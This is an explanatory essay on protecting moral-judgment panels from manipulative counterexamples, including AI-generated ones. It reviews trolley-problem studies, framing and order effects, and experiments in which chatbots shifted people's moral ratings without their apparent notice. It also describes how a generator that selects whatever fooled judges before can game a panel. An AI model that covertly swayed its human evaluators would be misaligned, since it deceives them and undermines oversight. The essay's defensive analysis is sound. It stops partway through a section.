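# Designing adjudication panels that resist manipulative moral cases

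## What does a panel judge, and what makes a moral case manipulative?

Moral philosophers test general principles against particular cases. Someone states a principle, someone else describes a situation in which the principle leads to a verdict that hardly anybody can accept, and the principle has to be revised or abandoned. In an early example from Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would repay the debt but would not be just, so the definition fails.

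Until recently people made such cases by hand, a few at a time. Language models can now write them in bulk. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline in which three models wrote 600 dilemmas to probe whatever principles the prompt listed, and the researchers kept 60 for experiments on persuading other models. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models attack definitions of 20 everyday concepts such as friendship and lying, with another model instance repairing the definition after each attack, over thousands of rounds. (These were definitions, not moral principles, so the results carry over only loosely.)

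A generator (the person or AI system that produces and selects the cases) might produce hundreds in an afternoon. A panel of judges then decides which of them really count against the principle by reading each case and giving a moral verdict on it, but a case can persuade the panel for bad reasons.

### The procedure

The standard cases come from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. Three versions are enough for almost everything that follows. In all three, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people.

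- In Switch, you can flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge. His body stops the trolley and he dies.
- In Drop, the hiker is standing on a trapdoor in the footbridge, and you open it from a distance. He falls and dies as before, but you never touch him.

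One very simple principle, called the numbers principle here, is that you may kill one person whenever that is the only way to save five. A generator produces Push, a case in which the principle implies that pushing the hiker is permissible. The panel reads the case and judges that pushing him is wrong. Because pushing him is not permissible, the principle is false, and Push refutes it.

That last inference is valid, so any error must come earlier. Either somebody misread what the principle implies or the panel reached a bad verdict.

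The classic repair is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good end would be wrong. A traditional Catholic version requires that the act itself be good or at least indifferent, that the agent intend only the good effect, that the bad effect not be the means to the good one, and that there be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm. The doctrine permits Switch, where the one death does nothing to save the five, but rules out Push and Drop, where the hiker's body stops the trolley. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, remarks that the doctrine seems to capture neatly how most nonconsequentialists (people who think more than outcomes decides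 whether an act is right) see diverting the trolley and pushing the bystander.

Loop is a famous new case for testing the repaired principle. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the body of the one man on the side track didn't stop it. His death now looks like a means to saving them, so double effect seems to imply that Loop is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *how subtly do philosophers analyze*, reports ratings from about 270 philosophers and 670 other people with graduate degrees. In both groups, 83% rated Loop and Switch the same. Even among the philosophers who said that killing as a means is worse, only 18% rated Loop worse than Switch.

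The 83% should be discounted as evidence against double effect, because 63% of the philosophers and 58% of the others gave the same rating to Switch, Loop, Drop and Push. People who see no difference between any of the cases tell us little about Loop in particular. A defender of double effect can also deny that the man's death in Loop is part of the agent's means. That question is hard to settle, since research by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Judges may therefore class the death as a side effect because they find Loop acceptable. Their moral verdict would then influence their view of what the principle implies, which was supposed to be independent of that verdict.

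A principle also has to be specific enough for a case to refute it. Sinhababu (2013), in *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect*, deliberately uses a weak version of the doctrine of double effect, on which intended harms are *sometimes* morally worse to produce than equal harms that are merely foreseen. No single case can refute this version, because it only claims "sometimes". So whoever runs the panel has to settle the principle's wording before the generator starts.

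### Winning a verdict the wrong way

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, asked about 1,400 people with graduate degrees to rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Push, where the person acts with their hands, averaged 5.3. Drop, where they use a lever instead, averaged 4.5, halfway between Push and Switch (3.7).

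Suppose a panel counts a case against the numbers principle when its average rating reaches 5. Push then counts against the principle and Drop doesn't, even though the same hiker dies and the same five people live in both. If touching the hiker is morally irrelevant, a generator that submits Push instead of Drop wins only because of how the case is staged.

A case is manipulative if it gets its verdict through a feature that judges would, on reflection, call morally irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use nearly the same test for bias, looking for factors that philosophers "would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection". Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a search that keeps whichever cases win will keep manipulative ones too.

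The definition has a causal part and a moral part. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) gives a usable criterion for the causal part, which is that a frame determines someone's belief if they would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame changed. In its example, Switch, people agree more readily with pulling the lever when the text describes this as saving the five than when it describes it as killing the one. The moral part is that the judges, once they notice the feature, reject it as a basis for their judgment.

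Legitimate persuasion also passes the causal test, but it differs from manipulation in the moral half. Socrates' case changes minds because the friend has gone mad, and anyone who changed their mind would give that as their reason. A version of Drop in which the hiker has agreed to be dropped would also shift verdicts, and consent is a reason people stand by. A case can be upsetting, or written by someone who badly wants to win, and still be sound.

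Vividness is harder to classify. Sinhababu argues that we imagine harms we intend more vividly than harms we merely foresee, that vivid images cause stronger aversion, and that stronger aversion makes us judge more harshly. On this account, the whole appeal of double effect comes from a distortion that occurs even when no one is manipulating us. The evidence for the link between aversion and harsher judgment comes partly from experiments in which disgusting smells made moral ratings harsher. That evidence now looks weaker. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, cite a meta-analysis that found only a small effect of incidental disgust, and no significant effect after correcting for publication bias. But smells are a poor stand-in for imagined deaths, so the idea survives as a hypothesis. Vividness is also difficult for a panel to assess because a vivid description may carry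 information. A judge who pictures the hiker's fall may be swayed by gore, or may have understood for the first time what the act involves.

Experiments on these judgments either show each version of a case to different people (a between-subjects design) or show every version to the same people (a within-subjects design). Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings. Push and Drop differed by d = 0.48, conventionally called a medium effect. At that d, a gap of 0.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

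The comparison between Push and Drop was between-subjects, as each respondent judged Switch plus one of the two. Researchers can't see any individual change their answer in such a comparison, but they can estimate how many would. If 90% approve under one wording and 20% under another, Demaree-Cotton infers that about 70 in every 100 would have answered differently under the other wording. That is a minimum, since people who shift in opposite directions cancel out. With a within-subjects design, researchers can see individual changes directly, but respondents can also see what was varied and make their answers more consistent. In data Schwitzgebel reports, where people rated all four cases, the averages ranged only from 4.0 to 4.4. The respondents and scenarios differed from those of the later study, so the smaller gaps can't be attributed to the design alone.

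### Who says that contact is irrelevant?

Everything above assumes that touching the hiker is irrelevant. Whether it is irrelevant is a moral question, and the panel's designer can easily answer it without noticing.

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that verdicts like the one against Push respond to how "up close and personal" a harm is, that this is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore distrust those verdicts. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the claim of irrelevance is itself a substantive moral intuition, which no experiment supplies. He thinks no reasonable philosopher would claim that it matters morally whether you harm someone with your hands or from a distance, but he doubts that such a crude distinction explains the verdict on Push. In Frances Kamm's Lazy Susan case, the five people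 sit on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to move them out of the trolley's way, but it will then ram a bystander and kill him. Kamm judges this permissible, even though you kill by pushing at close quarters. So something subtler separates Push from Switch, and Berker expects that once someone states what it is, people will disagree about its moral relevance much as they did before.

Kumar and May reach a similar conclusion. They agree that muscular force alone seems irrelevant, but it substantially influences judgments of harm only when the agent also acts and intends the harm. That combination resembles what the law calls battery, which is much less obviously irrelevant. They also warn that one can redescribe a relevant difference until it looks irrelevant. For example, "skin colour" sounds like no reason for an affirmative action policy, but "a history of mistreatment" does.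 Likewise, "force from the agent's muscles" sounds irrelevant, while "seizing a man who threatens nobody and using his body as a brake" sounds like a serious charge.

A designer who lists contact as an irrelevant feature excludes Push and saves the numbers principle, while a designer who leaves it off the list admits Push. Either choice settles part of the question the panel was meant to answer. The prompts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) show how casually a designer can make such a choice. They instruct a model to change exactly one "morally irrelevant detail" of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day, and to leave alone anything that "could affect moral judgment". This is harmless for weather, but the instruction doesn't distinguish between what does affect judgment and what ought to, and contact may affect judgment when it ought not to.

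Under the definition of a manipulative case, the judges decide the relevance question instead, which is better, though they won't be unanimous. In Schwitzgebel's data, 17% of philosophers and 27% of the others rated Push and Drop differently even when they saw both. The panel could at least answer the relevance question before learning which principle the answer supports.

Agreeing that a difference between two cases is morally irrelevant does not settle which judgment is unjustified. Kumar and May set out the argument as a schema: some difference D is the main reason a person judges two similar cases differently; D is morally irrelevant; so the person is unjustified in holding one or both of the judgments. If contact is irrelevant, Push and Drop deserve the same rating, but that rating could be 5.3, 4.5, or something else. Showing that a case is manipulative suspends its verdict, but does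 not establish the opposite verdict or support the numbers principle.

### What selection does to a good panel

A panel that is rarely fooled can still accept mostly unsound cases if sound ones are rare. Suppose a generator submits 1,000 cases, of which 10 are sound counterexamples, and the panel accepts 90% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. It then accepts 9 sound cases and about 50 unsound ones, so only about 15% of the cases it accepts are sound.

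Small changes to the panel move that figure by very different amounts:

| Panel | Sound cases accepted | Unsound cases accepted | Share of refutations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Accepts every sound case | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Accepts half as many unsound cases | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| Accepts twice as many unsound cases | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A panel's resistance to manipulation depends on how often it accepts unsound cases, and making it better at recognizing sound ones helps almost not at all. A generator that learns from past acceptances will raise the rate of unsound acceptances, because it will write more of whatever fooled the panel last time.

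The figure of 10 in 1,000 is illustrative, and the real rate may be higher. When Drucker and Mahowald ran their loop for 50 rounds, the share of counterexamples that an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted as valid fell from 48% to 9%. At those rates, about 94% of the refutations from the panel above would be real at the start and 64% at the end. Both estimates are probably too high, because on a sample of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, the AI judge accepted 60%, while five human raters with philosophical training or expertise accepted 32% on average. Current models may well find more sound counterexamples than the 2024 and 2025 models that wrote these, but they are presumably also better at making unsound ones look good.

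A panel can make two kinds of error. A false refutation is a case that the panel wrongly counts as refuting a principle, and the panel in the example makes about 50 of these. A missed refutation is a sound counterexample that the panel fails to accept, and the same panel makes one. A panel that rejects every case would make no false refutations but would miss every sound counterexample, so any defence has to be judged on both errors.

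Organisers can protect a panel from manipulation in five ways. They can present the same case under several framings to reveal verdicts that depend on the wording. They can counterbalance the order of cases across judges. They can choose judges for expertise and diversity, or blind them by withholding which principle a case tests, who wrote it and what verdict its author wants. They can also appoint a defender to answer each proposed refutation of the principle, though a skilful defender may persuade the panel to reject a sound counterexample.

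## How far can one case or one argument move a judge?

The panel in the last example accepted 5% of unsound cases, a figure chosen for illustration. The real figure depends partly on how easily a case, or an argument about a case, sways the judges. Psychologists have measured this in several ways.

### One case against one principle

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested almost exactly the move that a generator makes. In its case, Transplant, a doctor can save five dying patients by killing one person and harvesting that person's organs. The principle was that, when lives are at stake, the right thing is to "always take whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. This is stronger than the numbers principle, which only permits doing so.

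They recruited 195 people online and had everyone judge six short stories, three moral and three not. One group finished with Transplant. The control group read a story about incest instead of Transplant and finished with a non-moral story. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", which was recorded as a number from 0 to 100. The slider showed no numbers, to make it hard for people to repeat their answer from memory later. About six hours later, the participants came back, judged four unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

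Nobody rated the principle before reading Transplant, so the "drop" is a difference between two groups, not an observed change in any one person. The Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by d = 0.79 immediately and d = 0.59 six hours later. The paper shows the average ratings only in a graph, but the effect sizes can be converted to probabilities. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't read Transplant would agree more with the principle about 71% of the time at first and 66% of the time after the delay, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

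A second experiment with 373 people found larger gaps, with figures of 82% at first and 80% later. Among participants who rated the principle only after the delay, the figure was 67%, which suggests that Transplant had already changed their view before anyone asked about it.

The main weakness is dropout. Only 67 of the 195 people came back in the first experiment, and 117 usable participants remained in the second. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference in first ratings between those who returned and those who didn't, but the p-values in the second experiment were .10 and .09, so the two groups may still have differed.

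### Was that manipulation?

The participants appear to have reasoned well. The principle contains the words "always" and "whatever means", Transplant describes a means that hardly anyone accepts, and people who read that case trusted the principle less. If anything, they changed their ratings too little. A single accepted counterexample makes an "always" principle false, so someone who took the wording literally should have moved the slider to "completely disagree". Many participants presumably read the principle as a rule of thumb, which can have exceptions.

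Horne and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary", though they think it more likely that people had. If so, those participants learned from Transplant what the principle commits them to, which is a good reason to revise their view of it. But Horne and colleagues also cite the philosopher Derek Parfit as arguing that the usual verdict on Transplant doesn't conflict with utilitarianism. For instance, a utilitarian can say that if doctors killed patients for their organs, people would avoid hospitals and more of them would die. If Parfit is right, anyone who gave up utilitarianism because of Transplant misread what the theory implies.

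The experiment can't show what caused the verdict on Transplant itself. Everybody read the same version, so we don't know whether a less gruesome one would have moved them less. Persistence over six hours is evidence against a passing mood, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because people who have been misled also go on believing what they were led to believe. Still, people stand by the reason "you would be killing a patient for his organs" when they reflect, so Transplant looks sound under the definition of a manipulative case.

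### Arguing with a chatbot

Three papers from 2026 tested a stronger kind of influence, in which an AI system argues for a verdict. All used models from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight scenarios involving minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scenario again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. In the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios once more.

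| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently.

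The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but unusually high or low ratings tend to drift there anyway when people are asked again, so some of the measured shift could be regression to the mean. The neutral conversations can't be used to check for this because they mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis ruled out this explanation. A cleaner design would have assigned the direction of the argument at random.

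Participants also rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That seems too strong. It's unclear what it means to find a chat about cats "convincing", and participants weren't rating whether the chatbot was trying to change their mind. But the result gives organisers a reason not to rely on judges to report when a text has swayed them.

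In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at general leanings instead of single verdicts. They built one chatbot that argued from duty and another that argued from outcomes. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

The researchers separated the two leanings using process dissociation, which compares answers to two sorts of dilemma. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act violates a duty but produces the better overall result. In the other ten, the harm outweighs the benefit, so the act is wrong by both standards. R1 is the share of harmful acts that someone rejects in the first ten, and R2 is the share in the second ten. The outcome score is U = R2 − R1, and the duty score is D = R1 / (1 − U). Someone who rejects 50% of the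 harmful acts in the first ten and 90% in the second gets U = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A person can therefore score high on both, which a simple count of "utilitarian" answers would not show.

Scores were standardised, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation. The duty chatbot raised duty scores from −0.23 to 0.60, and they were still at 0.37 two weeks later. The outcome chatbot raised outcome scores from −0.24 to 0.60, and they were at 0.44 two weeks later. Neither chatbot reliably changed the other score. Retesting alone can't explain why the two groups' scores diverged, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the size of each chatbot's effect is uncertain. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may have partly remembered their conclusions.

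The second study, with 274 people, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, the duty chatbot raised duty scores by d = 0.77 and the outcome chatbot raised outcome scores by d = 0.67, though nobody checked whether these effects lasted. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The rise in duty scores was linked to lower agreement with 10 of the 11, while the rise in outcome scores had no such link. The statistical analysis can't prove that the shift toward duty caused the lower agreement. If the shift did cause it, a panel that reads a long run of one-sided arguments could carry the resulting bias into cases that nobody has argued about yet.

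The third paper comes closest to what a panel does. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older people whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, in Switch and in a version of Push. An experimenter reminded each participant of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud, then judged again. About 32% reversed their verdict in Switch and 37% in Push.

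Older participants reversed their judgments somewhat more often (39% against 23% in Switch, 41% against 32% in Push), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant. In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. People with low confidence were also more likely to reverse in Switch. General trust in AI made no reliable difference.

Some of the participants in Tamura and colleagues' study would have changed their answer anyway. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that verdicts change between sessions, mostly without any sign that people had found new reasons. Tamura and colleagues had no group that simply answered twice, and none that read a counterargument written by a human, so the share of changes due to the AI's argument is unknown. They also did not preregister the study. Reading an objection aloud in front of an experimenter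 probably adds some pressure to give way.

Even a smaller effect than these numbers suggest could overturn a panel's verdict. At the start, 73% of the participants thought it inappropriate to push the man. If they had all read the same argument for pushing and 37% of the opponents had switched, opposition would have fallen to 46%, and a panel that decides by majority would no longer have counted Push as a refutation of the numbers principle. This calculation assumes that people reverse equally often in both directions. The risk applies mainly to arguments that accompany a case, such as a defender's reply. A generator that submits only the bare case has less opportunity to sway the panel.

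### Did the reasons do the work?

Someone who changes their verdict after reading an argument may be updating sensibly or may have been unduly persuaded, and Tamura and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish the two. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate them in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas and larger samples.

In one of the dilemmas, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. In the first study (189 people), advice moved judgments equally well whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or from someone with a PhD in philosophy. In the second (490 people), some participants first saw the advisor give nonsensical advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. They rated this advisor as much less trustworthy,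 but when it later gave normal-looking advice on the test dilemma, the researchers found no sign that it persuaded them less.

In the third study, all 663 people received advice to take the selfish option, with either plausible reasons, absurd reasons (laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated), or no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma. On a 100-point scale, the bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding plausible reasons made no detectable difference, while absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation as long as the advice "seems good enough".

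This is a problem for a panel. "The AI recommended it" is a poor reason for a moral verdict, and most judges would presumably say so if asked, which makes this kind of influence manipulative in the sense used here. But the study doesn't show that reasons never matter. The plausible reasons were four sentences by GPT-4o in favour of breaking a promise to an uncle, and a better argument might have been more persuasive. The effect also requires a recommendation to defer to, which a case alone may not include.

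*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that people moved towards AI moral advice, even though they trusted human advisors more. The sample was 6,896 people in 12 countries, so the basic finding doesn't depend on small samples.

### Influences that barely work

Some supposed influences on moral judgment have turned out to be very weak. The best known is incidental disgust, which comes from a source unrelated to the case, such as a smell. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = 0.11. Given the spread of ratings in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley study, that would be about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, a quarter of the gap between Push and Drop. After a correction for publication bias, the estimate was −0.01, effectively zero. The paper treats even 0.11 as an upper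 bound, because other flaws in many of the experiments could have inflated it. The meta-analysis doesn't cover disgusting details in the case itself, which a generator can write.

Reasons can also have surprisingly little effect on moral judgments. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people decide a dilemma and then examine reasons for their choice, against it, or both. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who didn't take the course. On questions such as abortion and eating meat, the philosophy students' views moved, in either direction, only 0.26 points more than the other students' views on a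 seven-point scale.

A semester had little effect, while a five-minute chat shifted some ratings by more than a point. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the firmness of people's views may help explain the contrast. People surely hold firmer views on abortion than on a father who insists that his son become a pilot, one of the scenarios chosen for the Hong Kong experiment because people found them moderately immoral. Similarly, people who found the trolley cases difficult reversed their judgments more often. A panel is probably easiest to move on unfamiliar cases about which its members have no settled view, and a generator can produce plenty of those. Organisers could at least ask judges how confident they are, and be more suspicious of a refutation that depends on unsure judges.

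### From average texts to selected ones

The experiments above mostly test conversation, argument and advice. There is little evidence on cases that an automated search has selected for their success. Drucker and Mahowald's work on definitions is closely related, but it measured whether raters accepted a counterexample, not how far it changed their views. Philosophers have arguably selected Transplant too, by continuing to use it for about fifty years because it works, but they did so slowly and by hand.

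Experiments usually report the effect of an average text, which can understate the effect of a text that a generator has selected as its best. Suppose that irrelevant changes in wording shift verdicts by d = 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across changes. If the generator tries 100 changes and measures each one's effect perfectly, the best should have an effect of about 0.6. These inputs are invented, but they show how a search could find a strong influence among mostly weak ones.

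Measurement error makes the search less efficient. If only ten judges read each version, the winner's apparent effect would be about 1.3, mostly through luck, and its true effect would be about 0.3. Testing the winner on new judges would reveal the overestimate, but its true effect would still be three times the average.

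## Does counterbalancing the order of cases remove order effects?

A generator can also sway a verdict by choosing what the judges read just before the case. Psychologists call it an order effect when an earlier case changes the verdict on a later one. The standard precaution is counterbalancing, which means giving different judges the same cases in different orders and using each order equally often.

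Counterbalancing doesn't remove order effects, but it takes the choice of order away from the generator and lets organisers measure how much order matters. Earlier cases still influence each judge, so the panel's average can be far from what it would have been if judges had seen the case on its own.

### Two studies of philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers, other academics and non-academics to judge several pairs of cases. Some pairs resembled Push and Switch. Others concerned moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl) or the difference between acting and failing to act (snatching a drowning person's life vest, or not offering yours).

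Among philosophers, 54% rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for the other academics, and 53% and 68% for the non-academics. Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics were no less affected by the order, at 50% and 75%.

In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel (2012) writes that people who start with Push seem to condemn it, then notice that Switch is similar and condemn that too. People who start with Switch seem to accept it but still condemn Push when they reach it.

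At the end of the questionnaire, participants judged whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it if they had seen Switch before Push, against 46% if they had seen Push first. Ordering the moral luck pair to have the same effect widened the gap. When both pairs were ordered to make people see differences, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, against 28% when both were ordered the other way. For PhDs in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

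This would be a problem for a panel that tests principles, because order would affect the judges' view of the principle as well as their verdict on a case, and the judges would believe they had reached that view by reasoning.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study designed to give expertise a better chance of reducing order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on the same seven-point scale, where higher means worse and 4 is neutral.

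Half of the respondents were in a reflection condition. They were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or to other descriptions of it. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else.

The average ratings, across all respondents, were:

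| Case | Judged first | Judged second | Size of shift (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The average rating of Switch fell by a full point, from mildly good when it came first to very slightly bad when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of people rated Push and Switch alike, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

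Neither philosophical training nor reflection detectably reduced these shifts. The study had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between groups in how far order shifted their average ratings, so its null result is stronger evidence than usual. Reflection made respondents less likely to rate two cases alike (39% versus 54%), but order shifted their ratings about as much as everyone else's.

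Familiarity with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it and a self-reported stable opinion didn't help either. Ethics professors looked worse, if anything. The share who judged the two cases alike went from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% for other philosophers. With only 99 ethicists and many subgroup comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. Later studies of philosophers have confirmed the general finding, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

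Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects that the 2012 study used cases its philosophers already knew. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should report their usual answer, whatever they read a minute earlier. Rini suspects that the study mostly picked up fleeting or uncertain reactions, which philosophers wouldn't use to build a theory. Answers to the 2015 questions about familiarity and stability don't support this hopeful reading, though professionals may be reluctant to describe their own opinions as unstable. In any case, Rini's point is more reassuring about philosophy than about panels, because a panel collects quick verdicts on new cases, which are much closer to fleeting reactions than to a theorist's considered judgments.

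The same respondents also judged two cases about disasters. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them, while Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving no one. The other version gives the number who will die instead of the number saved. Among philosophers judging their first such case, 79% chose the risky program under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. For the others, the figures were 83% and 43%.

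Order mattered here as well. Everyone saw one disaster with the "die" wording and a different one with the "saved" wording, and their answers to the second disaster shifted towards those that the first wording produces. This also counts against one charitable explanation of the wording effect, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". If that were the explanation, the gap between the wordings should have been as large for the second disaster as for the first, but it was smaller.

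### Did the principles move too?

The 2012 result about double effect did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch had come first and 62% if it had come second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points higher with Switch second to 6 points higher with Switch first. This excludes the 2012 gap, when endorsement was 16 points higher with Switch first.

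That comparison isn't quite fair, because the disaster cases now came between the trolley cases and the question, the moral luck cases were gone, and half of the respondents had been told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to support a conclusion either way. The order effect on verdicts about cases is therefore well supported, but the evidence that order also affects which principles people endorse is a single finding that may depend on the rest of the questionnaire.

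The choice of cases did influence answers about a different principle. Respondents said whether it is better or worse to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way when helping several others. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% called personal harm better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Changing the order of the cases would not have prevented this difference, because the two groups had read different cases.

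### Why Switch moves and Push hardly does

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found that verdicts in earlier experiments shifted only for acts that people normally accept, and only when the case immediately before described an act that people condemn. Verdicts on Switch can therefore shift when it follows Push, but verdicts on Push don't shift because people condemn it wherever it appears.

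The pattern is a good approximation but probably not a strict rule. In the 2015 study, participants rated Push 0.3 points and Drop 0.5 points less bad after Switch, and both shifts were statistically significant. Smaller experiments would usually miss shifts of that size. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found a clear shift for Switch (d = 0.60) and none for Push. But with about 80 people in each order, they had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.18.

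The cause of the pattern is less clear. Wiegmann and Okan (2012) called the psychological mechanisms "still opaque" in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, and researchers have since tested two main explanations.

One explanation is that Push causes a strong emotional aversion that lingers and makes Switch seem worse, while Switch causes too little aversion to affect Push.

*Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) offers the other explanation, which concerns how people picture the causes and effects in each case. In Push there is a single chain, in which the push kills the man and his body saves the five. In Switch, the act has two separate effects, saving the five and killing the one. Someone who has just judged Push has been attending to the path from an act to a death, so they notice the same kind of path in Switch. Someone who starts with Switch attends to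 the path from the act to the rescue, but Push has no path to the rescue that bypasses the man's death, so nothing carries over.

One test used a case in which you save five people by pushing them off the tracks, and the trolley then kills somebody further along. If lingering emotion caused the order effect, judging Push first should make this case look worse. The causal theory predicts no effect, since neither case's structure maps onto the other's, and Mihailov and colleagues report that there was none.

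Their own experiments are more ambiguous. They replaced Push with a trapdoor version much like Drop, and order still affected how far apart people rated the two cases (d = 0.52 with Switch first, 0.24 with the trapdoor first). They take this as evidence against the emotional explanation. But dropping a man to his death is still upsetting, so the experiment reduced emotion but didn't eliminate it.

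They then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to break five cups and someone can divert it towards a single cup. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal structures as the trolley cases, but few people get emotional about cups. The order of the cases didn't affect whether people thought the act broke a household rule against breaking cups, but it did affect whether they thought the person *should* do it. They found diverting the train less acceptable after considering the cup-throwing case, and throwing a cup more acceptable after considering the train case. Neither theory predicts this pattern, which Mihailov and colleagues call a puzzle.

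A desire for consistency may also play a part, and Schwitzgebel mentions it as part of the explanation he and Cushman had in mind. Someone who has just given Push a 6 may feel awkward giving Switch a 2 unless they can say how the cases differ.

An order effect isn't necessarily an error. A judge who has just read Push may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills someone, which is relevant. Philosophers can't have learned much from cases they already knew, but members of an ordinary panel might learn from cases that are new to them. So the verdict of an unprimed judge (one who hasn't just read another case) isn't automatically right. It is still a useful baseline, because it is the only verdict that doesn't depend on which other cases the generator submitted.

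### What counterbalancing does to the numbers

The 2015 study was counterbalanced, so its averages show what the method gives you. Here is the gap between Push and Switch, calculated in three ways:

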